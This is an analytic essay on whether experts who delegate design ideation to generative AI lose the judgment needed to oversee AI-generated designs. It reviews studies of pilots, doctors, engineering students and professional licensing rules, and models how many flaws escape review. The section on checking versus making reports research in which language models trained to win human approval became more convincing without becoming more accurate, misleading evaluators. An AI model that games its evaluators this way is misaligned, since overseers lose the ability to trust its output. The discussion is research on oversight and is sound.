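Experts may keep their skill but stop using it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Respondents with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking (Margondai and colleagues), and those with more confidence in themselves said they did more (Riva and colleagues).

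These are impressions, and nobody tested whether the workers' judgments were right. A single survey also can't show whether anyone had changed. People may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where thinking less would be sensible. Even if their behaviour did change, the change would be overreliance rather than skill decay.

An architect who checks fewer plans gets less practice at finding faults, and over time may have good reason to trust herself less. The survey can't show whether this happens.

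### Pilots, accountants and how long skills last

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they have to take over when it fails. According to Margondai and colleagues, research by Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact under automation, but their cognitive skills got worse, including keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more.

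Other researchers disagree about pilots' manual skills. In their reply to the letters on colonoscopy, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had diminished these skills. The skills may depend on how often pilots still fly by hand, which varies by job.

Casner's result is the more worrying one for design, because diagnosing a failure is a form of judgment. An architect who stopped drawing might still be able to produce a neat plan by hand but be slower to see why a plan didn't work. However, she may stay more alert than a pilot supervising an autopilot, because choosing among twenty plans requires a decision about each, while the pilot spends hours watching a system that is nearly always right. Neither finding about pilots measures how quickly skill declines, so an architecture firm can't use either to work out how many months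 of approving AI-generated plans would be too many.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is evidence that they lost skill in producing work, but it doesn't show whether they could still tell a wrong set of accounts from a right one. The study also shows why the senior lawyers' three months without a loss are little evidence of what would happen over ten years.

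### The case against expecting a decline

The evidence on earlier tools is mostly reassuring, although people since Plato, who complained about writing, have predicted that tools would weaken the mind. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite Benge and Scullin's review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which technology users had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

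This record is limited evidence about experts. The calculator studies followed pupils who were still learning arithmetic, usually with a teacher who made sure they learned it. Healthy older people may find it easier to take up new technology, which would produce the link with impairment even if the technology had no benefit. And a person can avoid dementia but still lose the ability to judge a floor plan.

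Satellite navigation is a more worrying precedent than the calculator. Margondai and colleagues describe research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. Navigation is also closer to delegated ideation, since the device proposes the route and the driver accepts it. However, people with a poor sense of direction may rely on it most.

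Generative AI could differ from all these tools because it composes whole answers, while a calculator leaves the user to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with little support so far. They say the field evidence of skill loss consists of one contested colonoscopy study, the findings about pilots, and some small or correlational research. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) also say that early studies don't establish a lasting decline after people stop using AI. They cite a review by Žnidarič and colleagues, who found that most of the evidence was short-term or correlational.

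Riva and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. The agents kept some of this improvement during outages of the assistant, and may have learned good answers from it. The study measured production, in a job where the same problems recur.

### How much of this applies to architects

Like an architect, a doctor can go years without hearing about a mistake. The fall in detection was visible only because the Polish centres recorded the result of every colonoscopy. A difference of six patients in a hundred is too small for a doctor to notice without such records. An architecture firm that doesn't count the faults its reviewers catch could have a decline of the same size without knowing.

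Design work is also slower than colonoscopy. The Polish doctors each performed about 115 colonoscopies in the two periods combined, while an architect might approve only a few buildings in that time. Three months of delegation could therefore be too short either to harm her judgment or to give her the practice at criticising AI drafts that may have helped the senior lawyers.

Changes in skill are harder to measure in design because the criteria are looser. Patent drafting is a better comparison than colonoscopy because a good claim, like a good plan, has to satisfy several criteria at once, and its weaknesses may emerge only in a dispute years later. Even so, the raters in the patent experiment had a common scoring guide. If judges agreed as little as those in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a real decline in architects' ability to rank plans could go undetected. An architect's standards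 might also drift towards whatever the AI usually produces while her confidence stays the same.

The colonoscopy and patent studies mainly tested whether experts could find what was wrong with something in front of them. When a lawyer adds a claim that a draft should have contained, the task is closest to an architect noticing that the courtyard plan is missing. The redlining scores don't separate these additions from other corrections, so even the senior lawyers' gain can't show whether they got better at noticing omissions.

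## Can judgment be learned or maintained without generating?

If people learn to judge well only by doing the work themselves for years, as the senior patent lawyers and the Polish doctors did, a graduate who delegates ideation from the first day may never learn to. But people may also be able to learn evaluation by practising it directly, with a teacher. The best-measured attempt to teach it comes from structural engineering, where a result can be clearly wrong.

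### Teaching students to doubt a result

James Hanson interviewed practising engineers about how they find errors, then taught their methods to undergraduates. *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results* (Hanson, 2006) compared two classes on the same compulsory course. The 2004 class took the traditional version, and the 2005 class also learned how to evaluate results. *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results* (Hanson and Brophy, 2009) added two later classes, which also learned to reflect on why their guesses were right or wrong.

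All four classes answered the same six multiple-choice questions in their final exam. A typical question of this kind shows a loaded beam and four drawings of how it might bend, only one of them reasonable. Students had to pick the most reasonable answer and justify it, or explain what was wrong with the other three. They had about five minutes per question, too little for a full calculation, so the test measured judgment more than production. Eight practising engineers took the same test.

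| Group | Number | Picked the most reasonable answer | Score for justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, traditional course | 34 | 50% | 49% |
| 2005, taught to evaluate results | 48 | 67% | 70% |
| 2006, also taught to reflect | 44 | 66% | 69% |
| 2007, also taught to reflect | 30 | 69% | 69% |
| Practising engineers | 8 | 92% | 72% |

The engineers picked the right answer almost twice as often as the traditionally taught students. Guessing would have scored 25%. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap in correct answers and nearly all of the gap in justification. Hanson reported in a later opinion piece, after 14 years of teaching this way, that students in a more advanced elective now justify their answers better than the engineers do, but he gave no figures for the elective.

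A better justification doesn't necessarily show better judgment. The engineers were usually right but often couldn't explain why, and the Finnish architects designed well but seldom stated their reasons. Hanson's students had just spent a term learning to write such explanations. For someone checking the clinic's beams, picking out the wrong result matters more than explaining why it is wrong.

Three trained classes in a row scored between 66% and 69%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. However, Hanson had only one untrained class to compare them with, and he didn't assign students to classes at random. He and Brophy also put similar questions in earlier exams and let students practise on old ones, so part of the gain may be familiarity with the format. There were only eight engineers, and seven had a master's degree, so some of their lead may come from extra study rather than experience.

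The training had no clear effect when students reviewed somebody else's work, which is closer to what the clinic's architect does. In interviews at the end of the course, students thought aloud while checking one solution that another engineer had worked out by hand and one from a computer model. In 2004, 10 of 16 students assessed the hand solution correctly, and 8 of 15 did so for the computer results. In 2007, after the training, 6 of 14 were correct on the hand solution and 10 of 14 on the computer results. Hanson and Brophy call these results inconclusive.

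The interviews also showed that the training didn't change how students checked computer results. Every student used numbers to check the hand solution, but only 7 of 16 in 2004 and 5 of 15 in 2007 did so for the computer results. Most just considered whether the diagrams had the right general shape. Students who knew how to make an estimate often didn't make one when the answer came from a computer.

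### Long calculations and short ones

Hanson's training included a lot of generation, though much of it was quick. In one classroom example, snow has drifted against an air conditioning unit, so it lies unevenly on a 30-foot roof beam. Students add up the snow's weight, 3,750 pounds, and treat it as spread evenly, at 125 pounds per foot. The formula for the clinic's beam then gives a bending moment of 125 × 30² ÷ 8, or about 14,100 pound-feet, while the accurate answer is 16,000. Students also have to predict that the estimate will be too low, because spreading out the drift moves weight away from the middle of the beam, where it has the most effect.

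Homework followed a similar pattern. Students guessed some feature of the answer, made a rough calculation, solved the problem in full, and checked that the forces balanced. Then they used the rough calculation and the checks to argue that their solution was reasonable, and explained why their guess had been close or far off. In the last third of the course, a computer program produced the full solution. Students didn't learn the method the program used, but they still had to guess, estimate and check.

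That last third most resembles delegated ideation, although the students only had to analyse a structure the textbook had already proposed. An architect could similarly spend a few minutes generating, instead of a week, by estimating how large the clinic's waiting area should be before she looks at the AI's plans.

The traditionally taught students had also generated plenty of solutions, yet they picked the right answer only half the time. So generating solutions doesn't guarantee good judgment, and teaching people to check results seems to help. Hanson made room for the new material by cutting two of the four sessions on a long hand method for complex structures, and the students' judgment still improved. This supports replacing some long generation exercises with short, targeted ones. Testing whether students can learn to judge without generating anything would have required a class that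 only studied and criticised finished solutions.

Hanson and Brophy also limit their claim to analysis, which means predicting how a given structure behaves. Their three main tools (physical principles, approximations and expected features of the answer) work well there, but they say design results need other tools, such as rules of thumb and experience. For example, an architect can't use a force balance to determine that the waiting area belongs around a courtyard.

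### Marking like an examiner

In *Formative assessment that bites*, Haynes describes how civil engineering master's students at the University of Salford practised judging whole designs. They marked a specimen answer to a structural design exam question, compared their marks with a lecturer's, and then marked one another's answers. On average, they gave the specimen about 10% more than an examiner would have. When they repeated the exercise in their next module, on bridges, their average was within 3% of the examiner's mark.

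Haynes's own table suggests that students were even more generous at first. Over five years, 186 students gave the specimen an average of 68 out of 100, while the lecturer gave it 55. He doesn't give yearly figures for the bridge exercise.

Graduates in Bolton did a similar exercise while preparing for a professional exam. They gave one of the proposed structures an average of 4.6 marks out of 16, while the examiner gave it 1. Haynes says the examiner failed that part of the answer largely because the sketches lacked the information needed to show that the structure was workable and stable. Haynes concludes that students overrate work at first because they don't realise what is missing or wrong. The clinic's architect would likewise have to notice that the courtyard is missing.

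The Salford exercise had no control group, so the improvement could have several causes. The students had taken a design exam in the same style and studied for another term before they marked the bridge. The bridge solution may also have been easier to mark. The students were also designing structures throughout the year, so their marking could have improved from generating designs as much as from judging them.

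A class's average mark can also move closer to an examiner's without any student spotting more faults. Students who learn that examiners are strict can take ten marks off everything. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out. If one student gives 75 and another gives 35, their average matches the lecturer's 55, although each is 20 marks off. So the exercise shows only that the classes' average marks moved closer to an examiner's over a year of practice and feedback. A stronger test would give half the students no marking practice, then have everyone rank several unfamiliar designs.

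Haynes also noticed that students answered multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong options, without first deciding what the right answer should look like. Hanson's students may have done the same. An architect who chose among twenty AI-generated clinic plans by elimination could approve one and never notice that a better plan was missing.

### Comparing designs before making one

*Learning by Evaluating (LbE)*, by Jackson, Mentzer and colleagues, describes a method in which students judge other people's work before they begin their own. The teacher collects examples and chooses a question, such as which of two design journals is more credible. Students see two examples at a time, pick one and give a reason. The class then discusses what makes a good example and starts designing.

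In an experiment by some of the same researchers, 550 undergraduates on an introductory design course wrote a short statement of who their users were, what those users needed and why. Students in randomly chosen sections first spent 20 minutes comparing earlier students' statements. Instructors also judged the new statements by comparing them in pairs, and they rated those from the chosen sections significantly higher. The researchers cautioned that these statements were better than those of the other students but not necessarily good.

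This is evidence that judging helps people produce, but the clinic's architect needs to know whether producing helps people judge. The researchers didn't test whether the students had become better judges.

Bartholomew, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impacts of Differentiated Stimulus Materials*, randomly assigned 468 design students to compare only good examples, only poor ones or a mixture, to test whether the quality of the examples affected the students' own projects. The three groups' projects were about equally good. RM Compare's *The State of Learning by Evaluating*, an overview from the company whose software the researchers used, concludes that students learn from the act of comparing itself. But every group compared examples, so the experiment can't show that comparing helped.

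The examples students saw affected their standards. According to RM Compare, some students who had seen only high-quality work described excellent examples as average. An architect who sees only competent AI-generated plans might similarly lose her sense of how good or bad a plan can be.

Other studies did examine how well students judge, with mixed results. In *Examining the Validity of Adaptive Comparative Judgment for Peer Evaluation* (Mentzer, Lee and Bartholomew, 2021), students on a design course ranked 124 of their teams' problem statements by repeatedly choosing the better of two. The combined ranking was highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1. It didn't correlate with instructors' grades for the same statements, but it moderately predicted the grades for the teams' final projects. Perhaps the students saw something that the instructors' grading scheme missed. But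 the consistency shows only that the students shared a standard, which could have been a poor one.

Students agreed with teachers more when they judged creativity. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgment to Holistically Assess Creativity of Design Solutions*, Reid, Sorby and Seery (2023) had 46 first-year engineering students and 23 faculty members rank 101 designs for a ping-pong ball launcher. The two groups' rankings correlated at 0.53. Neither ranking was very reliable, so even groups with identical standards would probably have reached only about 0.7. First-year students have designed little, so their agreement with faculty suggests that some judgment doesn't depend on years of designing. But nobody checked whether the highly ranked launchers would work.

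*Improving Student Design Through Critical Evaluation* (Jackson, Mentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports on four years of using the method with high school engineering students. The students tended to give short reasons based on surface features and didn't weigh one quality against another. Their spoken thoughts were as limited as their written comments, so difficulty with writing wasn't the cause. How well an idea was presented strongly predicted whether students chose it, even when a software error had caused the poor presentation. Practice at comparing designs evidently doesn't protect beginners from the illusion of completeness, at least not without more guidance. The researchers were still analysing whether the method improved students' own designs.

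Another argument for starting with finished work applies to beginners. *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks* (2013) describes a pattern in which novices learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems, while people with prior knowledge learn more from solving them. If the pattern held in architecture, a new graduate might begin by studying annotated plans, and a veteran would gain more from designing. However, researchers have mostly found this pattern in highly structured tasks, and laying out a clinic is not highly structured.

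### Remedies with some evidence

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to explain to themselves why the two differ. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions that forced people to think reduced overreliance. But earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. An architect could write down where the escape stair's doors should go before she opens the AI's plan, but it is less clear how she would commit to an answer about a whole building.

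AI explanations seem a poor substitute. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations alone didn't reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it, possibly by making people trust the AI more.

Predicting a result before running the tool can also expose a mistake, though the catapult experiment suggests that people have to be fairly confident in the prediction. Hanson's classes offer a weak test of formal guesses. Students got full credit for any guess, so they had no reason to calculate the answer first. The guesses were part of the lessons on reflection, which began in 2006, and that year's class scored no higher than the 2005 class. But the 2005 class had already learned to estimate and to anticipate the shape of an answer, so formal guesses may have added little. The result doesn't show that people can skip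 predicting altogether.

Firms could also have reviewers do some design work, which might keep them in a creator's mindset. Berg's laboratory experiment offers some support for this, but it tested only a few minutes of inventing products, without AI, and giving every partner in an architecture firm one project of their own is a much larger change.

### Remedies that are still proposals

If the architect sketched her own clinic before seeing the AI's plans, she would have an alternative to compare them with. Sketching first might also keep her from fixating on them. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) cites an experiment in which designers who saw AI-generated images became more fixated and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. That is a reason to sketch first, but the experiment did not measure the designers' judgment.

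The same experiment suggests that people can transfer their fixation from an earlier example to the AI's images, so a quick sketch might not protect the architect for long. She could also become attached to her sketch and reject a better plan because it looks different. A trial could have half the architects sketch for twenty minutes while the other half study the brief, then ask all of them what is wrong with a set of AI-generated plans and what is missing from the set.

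Teachers of structural engineering have proposed other ways to make people think before they trust a model. IStructE's *Understanding of structural behaviour*, a guide for university teachers, suggests asking students how a structure might fail before they model it, and having them look for faults in computer models. MacLeod's *Curriculum development* describes a course at the University of Strathclyde in which students modelled a structure on a computer and used checklists to review the model and its results. Both approaches resemble Hanson's training, but neither document reports whether they improved anyone's judgment.

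Combining critique with feedback from finished buildings depends on people finding out when they were wrong. The Salford students got feedback within hours, but it came from a lecturer, who could also be wrong. Feedback from finished buildings is more reliable but slower. IStructE recommends studying past failures and visiting sites, then discussing which parts of the structure carry the load.

An architecture firm could avoid the wait for feedback by using old projects. It could show a reviewer the original plans of a clinic that opened five years ago, ask her to predict what staff and patients complained about, and then show her the complaints. She could judge many buildings this way without designing any of them. The firm would have to include clinics that worked well, or she would learn to find fault with everything. It would also need to keep records of how its buildings perform.

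Periodically working without AI is meant to prevent skill decay. Van de Sande and colleagues proposed this for doctors but didn't test it. If AI did cause the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, frequently performing colonoscopies without AI wasn't enough to prevent it, perhaps because the doctors never had to go long without the software.

The type of unaided work probably matters as well. An architect who designs a small house without AI every year practises generating designs, but she may get little practice at finding faults in twenty plans drawn by someone else. Nobody has established how often architects should work without AI, or for how long.

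## What would weaker judgment do to human oversight of AI-generated designs?

An architect who signs off an AI-generated clinic plan is overseeing the AI, because her job is to stop a bad design before anyone builds it. The argument that this oversight will weaken has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight works only if the people doing it can tell good designs from bad ones.
2. People gain and keep that ability partly by generating designs.
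3. Delegated ideation takes most of that generating away from them.
4. So as delegated ideation spreads, oversight weakens, unless something makes up for the lost practice.

Oversight might not need good human judges if software catches the flaws in a design, or if the AI makes so few mistakes that it hardly matters who approves its work. Even good judges aren't always enough, because someone who relies too much on the AI may not check its designs.

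The claim that judgment depends partly on generating is the least certain premise. Hanson's engineering students got better at picking out wrong results while doing fewer long calculations, and senior patent lawyers judged drafts better after three months with an AI assistant. Nobody has measured how much generating good judgment requires. If a few short exercises provide most of the benefit, architects could delegate nearly everything else and lose little, but they couldn't if good judgment takes years of designing whole buildings.

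Experts lose practice only if they delegate a lot of their design work. An architect who designs a clinic herself and has an AI render it is still generating designs. A firm could use the time AI saves to give juniors more design work, though one under pressure over fees may prefer to take on more projects.

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, makes a similar argument about freelancers. A writer who now corrects AI drafts spends her time removing errors instead of developing her writing. Rajpal expects AI to take over the correcting too, which would leave the writer with neither her old craft nor a new one. The position paper draws on unfinished interviews, and nobody tested the freelancers' judgment. But it adds a risk that doesn't depend on lost skill, which is that clients pay less for correcting than for writing because they think almost anyone can do it. If clients saw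 plan review that way and paid less for it, the architect would have less time for each plan.

### Is checking easier than making?

Researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under human control often assume that people can check work they couldn't have produced. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues based their plan for training AI systems partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. In one of their examples, a person judges a new computer chip design with the help of AIs that simulate its performance, calculate its heat output and look for security holes.

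In mathematics, checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing one. Multiplying 73 by 97 to check that they are factors of 7,081 is easier than finding those factors. But it is easy to write a computer program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, while Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Designers can have a similar advantage over reviewers. An architect who begins the clinic by drawing a clear route from each room to the escape stair, and then keeps those routes clear, knows they work, but a reviewer of the finished plan has to trace every route.

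Experiments with AI-generated text and code suggest that people often miss flaws. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by an AI. Two years later, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. Although people's ability to judge hadn't changed, they accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

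Translators have had a similar problem for longer. According to Rajpal, correcting a machine translation that reads well but is inaccurate can take more care than translating the text from scratch.

Even where checking a design is easier than making one, someone who never makes designs may be bad at checking them. An engineer can check a beam in a minute and may need a week to design the whole frame, but a person who has never designed a frame might be unable to do either. The argument about oversight concerns how people's ability to check designs changes when they stop making them, and knowing that checking is easier doesn't settle that.

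For the clinic, the answer depends on the kind of judgment.

| Kind of judgment | Is checking easier than making? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an error | Usually | The standard is clear, although confirming that a plan has no errors means checking every door and dimension |
| Checking feasibility | Partly | Recalculating a beam is quick, but ground conditions and local prices aren't on the drawing |
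| Ranking designs | It is faster, but may be no more reliable | Comparing two plans takes less time than drawing them, but there is no answer key |
| Noticing that a better option is missing | No | The reviewer has to think of the courtyard plan herself |

The assumption therefore holds best for finding errors, which is also the easiest kind of judgment to automate.

### How many flaws get through?

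A hypothetical example shows how much a decline in judgment could matter. Suppose architects submit N designs for approval, a share e of them contain a serious flaw, and reviewers detect a share d of the flawed ones. The number of flawed designs that escape is

N × e × (1 − d)

If 5% of 1,000 designs are flawed, reviewers who detect 80% of the flawed designs let 10 of the 50 through. If detection falls to 60%, they let 20 through, because the share they miss doubles from 20% to 40%. A fall from 95% to 90% would also double the number missed, so a small decline in detection causes the largest proportional increase in missed flaws where reviewers are very good.

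| Designs | Flaw rate | Detection rate | Escaped flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 15 |

An AI that halves the flaw rate would make up for the weaker reviewers. But if it also lets firms produce three times as many designs, 30 flawed ones get through. Each client's risk is still 1%, while the public gets three times as many flawed buildings as before. Tsigkari and Tarabishy, two architects at Foster + Partners, warn that without systems for verification, the profession will make more errors and make them faster.

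The architect's twenty clinic plans count as one design in this example, because nobody will build the nineteen she rejects. More candidates could still lower her detection rate. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that having many ideas to assess leads evaluators to use mental shortcuts that disfavour novelty, and that they overrate fluent AI output regardless of the quality of the idea.

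The detection rate can also fall without reviewers getting worse. Suppose 40 of the 50 flawed designs have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one. Reviewers catch 38 of the obvious flaws and 2 of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. A better AI then eliminates 20 of the obvious flaws. With the same skill, the reviewers now catch 19 obvious flaws and 2 subtle ones out of 30, or 70%, even though they miss 9 flawed designs instead of 10. A firm would have to test its reviewers each year on planted flaws of the same difficulty to know whether they were losing skill.

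### A decline in which nobody gets worse

Reviewers' average judgment could fall even if no individual reviewer got worse. In another hypothetical example, a firm has ten reviewers who learned by designing buildings, and each detects 80% of flaws. In 2026, the firm starts training new graduates only by having them choose among AI-generated plans. Graduates need ten years to become reviewers, so until 2036 the firm can replace retiring reviewers with people who also learned by designing. After that, one veteran retires each year, and the replacement detects 60% of flaws.

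| End of year | Reviewers who learned by designing | Reviewers who learned by selecting | Average detection rate | Escapes from 50 flawed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 10 |
| 2036 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 10 |
| 2041 | 5 | 5 | 70% | 15 |
| 2046 | 0 | 10 | 60% | 20 |

A researcher who tested the same people every year would find no skill decay, because the newcomers would never have learned the skill. A firm's records would also show no problems for the first ten years. By the time problems appeared, half the people who could teach others to design without AI might have retired.

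The 60% is the most important assumption here. If the firm taught its graduates to judge well in some other way, they might also reach 80%, and nothing would change. They might even do better than the veterans at spotting mistakes typical of AI.

Several professional bodies and practitioners worry about this delay. AIA's *Position Statement* (2026) mentions experts who see risks to early-career architects if firms don't redesign how they mentor and develop them. An opinion piece in STRUCTURE magazine recommends teaching new engineers simple hand calculations and rules of thumb, which they will use as "sanity" checks when they become mentors themselves. Tsigkari and Tarabishy suggest that schools and professional bodies may need to require site work, renovation or physical making before people practise with AI. They add that apprenticeship never shared practical knowledge evenly, because it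 favoured people who fitted the profession's dominant culture. Some architects who trained the old way may therefore never have learned to judge as well as the example assumes.

### What the rules ask of the person who signs

Professional bodies mostly agree that professionals remain responsible for work they produce with AI. In 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), an association of American licensing boards, adopted a position statement under which licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility for their decisions, must check AI output independently, and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors included the text in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter telling licensees that Idaho had not made the statement law.

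Architects' institutes take a similar position. AIA's *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025) holds architects accountable for AI-assisted work and calls for qualified professionals to review and validate all AI output. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC, 2026) adds that newcomers must continue to develop judgment through mentorship and practice.

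In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the federation Engineers Europe, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) advise engineers to approve only work they understand well enough to justify. For high-risk uses, they recommend an independent review that checks both whether the design is correct (verification) and whether it suits its purpose (validation). The architect would verify the clinic's corridor widths, and validate the plan by asking whether the clinic would work for patients and staff.

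The strictest requirement comes from *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors. An engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This comes close to requiring that people who judge designs can still generate them. For the clinic's beam, the engineer would have to be able to calculate the bending moment by some other means. It is less clear what the rule would mean for a floor plan, since copying the AI's plan takes much less skill than designing an equally good clinic. (The guidelines don't cover architects.)

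The North Carolina board also expects engineers to review and direct work throughout its development. They may have little chance to do this when an AI produces a whole design in a minute.

These documents require competence, but they don't test whether a licensed professional can still find flaws in AI-generated work. In Britain, the Architects Registration Board's *The Architects Code* (2025) also requires architects to maintain their competence throughout their careers, but it sets no such test and doesn't mention AI. According to the law firm Beale & Co, the surveyors' standard on AI is enforceable, while RIBA's position is advisory. However, enforcing a duty to take responsibility doesn't test skill.

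American regulators test engineers mainly when they enter the profession. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) describes model rules under which applicants generally pass two exams and show experience of increasing quality and responsibility. Many states let applicants take the second exam before they finish gaining that experience, so passing it doesn't show what the experience taught them. In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) supports applicants' use of AI in the registration process. Assessors may therefore have to work out how much of an application reflects the applicant's own judgment.

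In North Carolina, the board can require a disciplined engineer to retake an exam, according to the state transport department's *Ethics Program 2026* (NCDOT, 2026). But this test comes only after the board has found a reason to discipline the engineer.

Guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers comes closest to making access to AI depend on competence. It suggests that firms not give their newest engineers tools that do graduates' traditional work until those engineers have shown they understand the work without the tools. The guidance leaves firms to decide how engineers show this, and it would not detect skill decay in the senior engineers who review the designs.

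Airline pilots, by contrast, must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle failures. A licensing board could test architects and engineers similarly by asking them every few years to find faults planted in a set of plans. This would show whether they can find errors, but not whether they would notice that the courtyard plan was missing.

### Could machines do the judging?

If people become worse at judging designs, machines might take over much of the judging. Tsigkari and Tarabishy compare the change to the invention of printing. Before it, readers had to trust the scribe because they couldn't check his work. Printed books let readers compare and dispute what they read, which moved authority from a person to a process. Similarly, anyone with the right tools can now compare a senior architect's opinion with thousands of earlier buildings or test it in a simulation.

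Code-checking software is well suited to finding errors such as a door that blocks an escape stair. It can check every door without fatigue, if someone has translated the rule correctly and the doors are labeled properly in the building model. Fagan and Watts (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Architect*, ask who would be responsible if an AI tool wrongly reported that a design complied with British regulations. Making the architect liable would answer that question, but it wouldn't help her catch the tool's mistake.

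Simulation can test much of a design's feasibility, including its structure, daylight and evacuation times. The results depend on the quality of the model, and getting them quickly can make a bad model harder to notice. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Technology and digital* page explains that slow hand calculations used to give engineers time to rethink their models. Now that results come quickly, engineers need more formal ways to assess whether a model is reliable. Those methods can replace some of that rethinking, but people still need judgment to apply them sensibly.

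Physical tests don't depend on the computer model being right, but they often come late, and people can misread the results. The test at Sleipner revealed the flaw only when the platform sank, and the Hartford designers didn't take the measured sag seriously.

AI reviewers are more flexible because they can criticise a whole design in words. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to review code, and it caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. Code is easier to test than a floor plan, but the result shows that a machine can outperform people at finding errors in another machine's work.

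How much an AI reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the human. Suppose each detects 60% of the 50 flawed designs in the earlier example. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% of the flawed designs (0.4 × 0.4), so 8 get through. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20 get through, as if the human had worked alone. An AI reviewer with the same training as the AI designer may also fail to recognize the flaws the designer tends to overlook.

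To rank designs, an AI reviewer needs a standard to learn from. De Freitas and colleagues warn that AI trained on a panel's past decisions will repeat the panel's biases on a larger scale, and that people check a recommendation less when it comes with a rationale. They suggest training AI on how products performed after launch, and hiding its rationale from evaluators. An architecture firm could train a reviewer on complaints from finished clinics, but few firms will have enough of this data.

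An AI reviewer could also suggest the courtyard plan if the architect asked it what was missing from the set. She would then have to decide whether the courtyard was worth the longer corridors. People would still have to choose the criteria and decide how to weigh them, such as privacy against daylight. Clients and patients may be better placed than the architect to make some of these choices.

Someone also has to judge the AI reviewers. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) believes that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Those people could test an AI reviewer by planting faults in designs and by comparing its predictions with what happens in finished buildings. Neither test requires an expert to review every design. But planting realistic faults takes people who know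 how designs go wrong, so a profession that relied on AI reviewers might still need good human judges, though far fewer of them.

Each firm might then hope that another firm would train those judges. Tsigkari and Tarabishy point out that architects can argue for human oversight but can't require it, because developers choose how to buy design work, governments set regulations and insurers define liability. Unless developers, governments or insurers insist on experts who can still design without AI, few firms will have a commercial reason to pay to train them.
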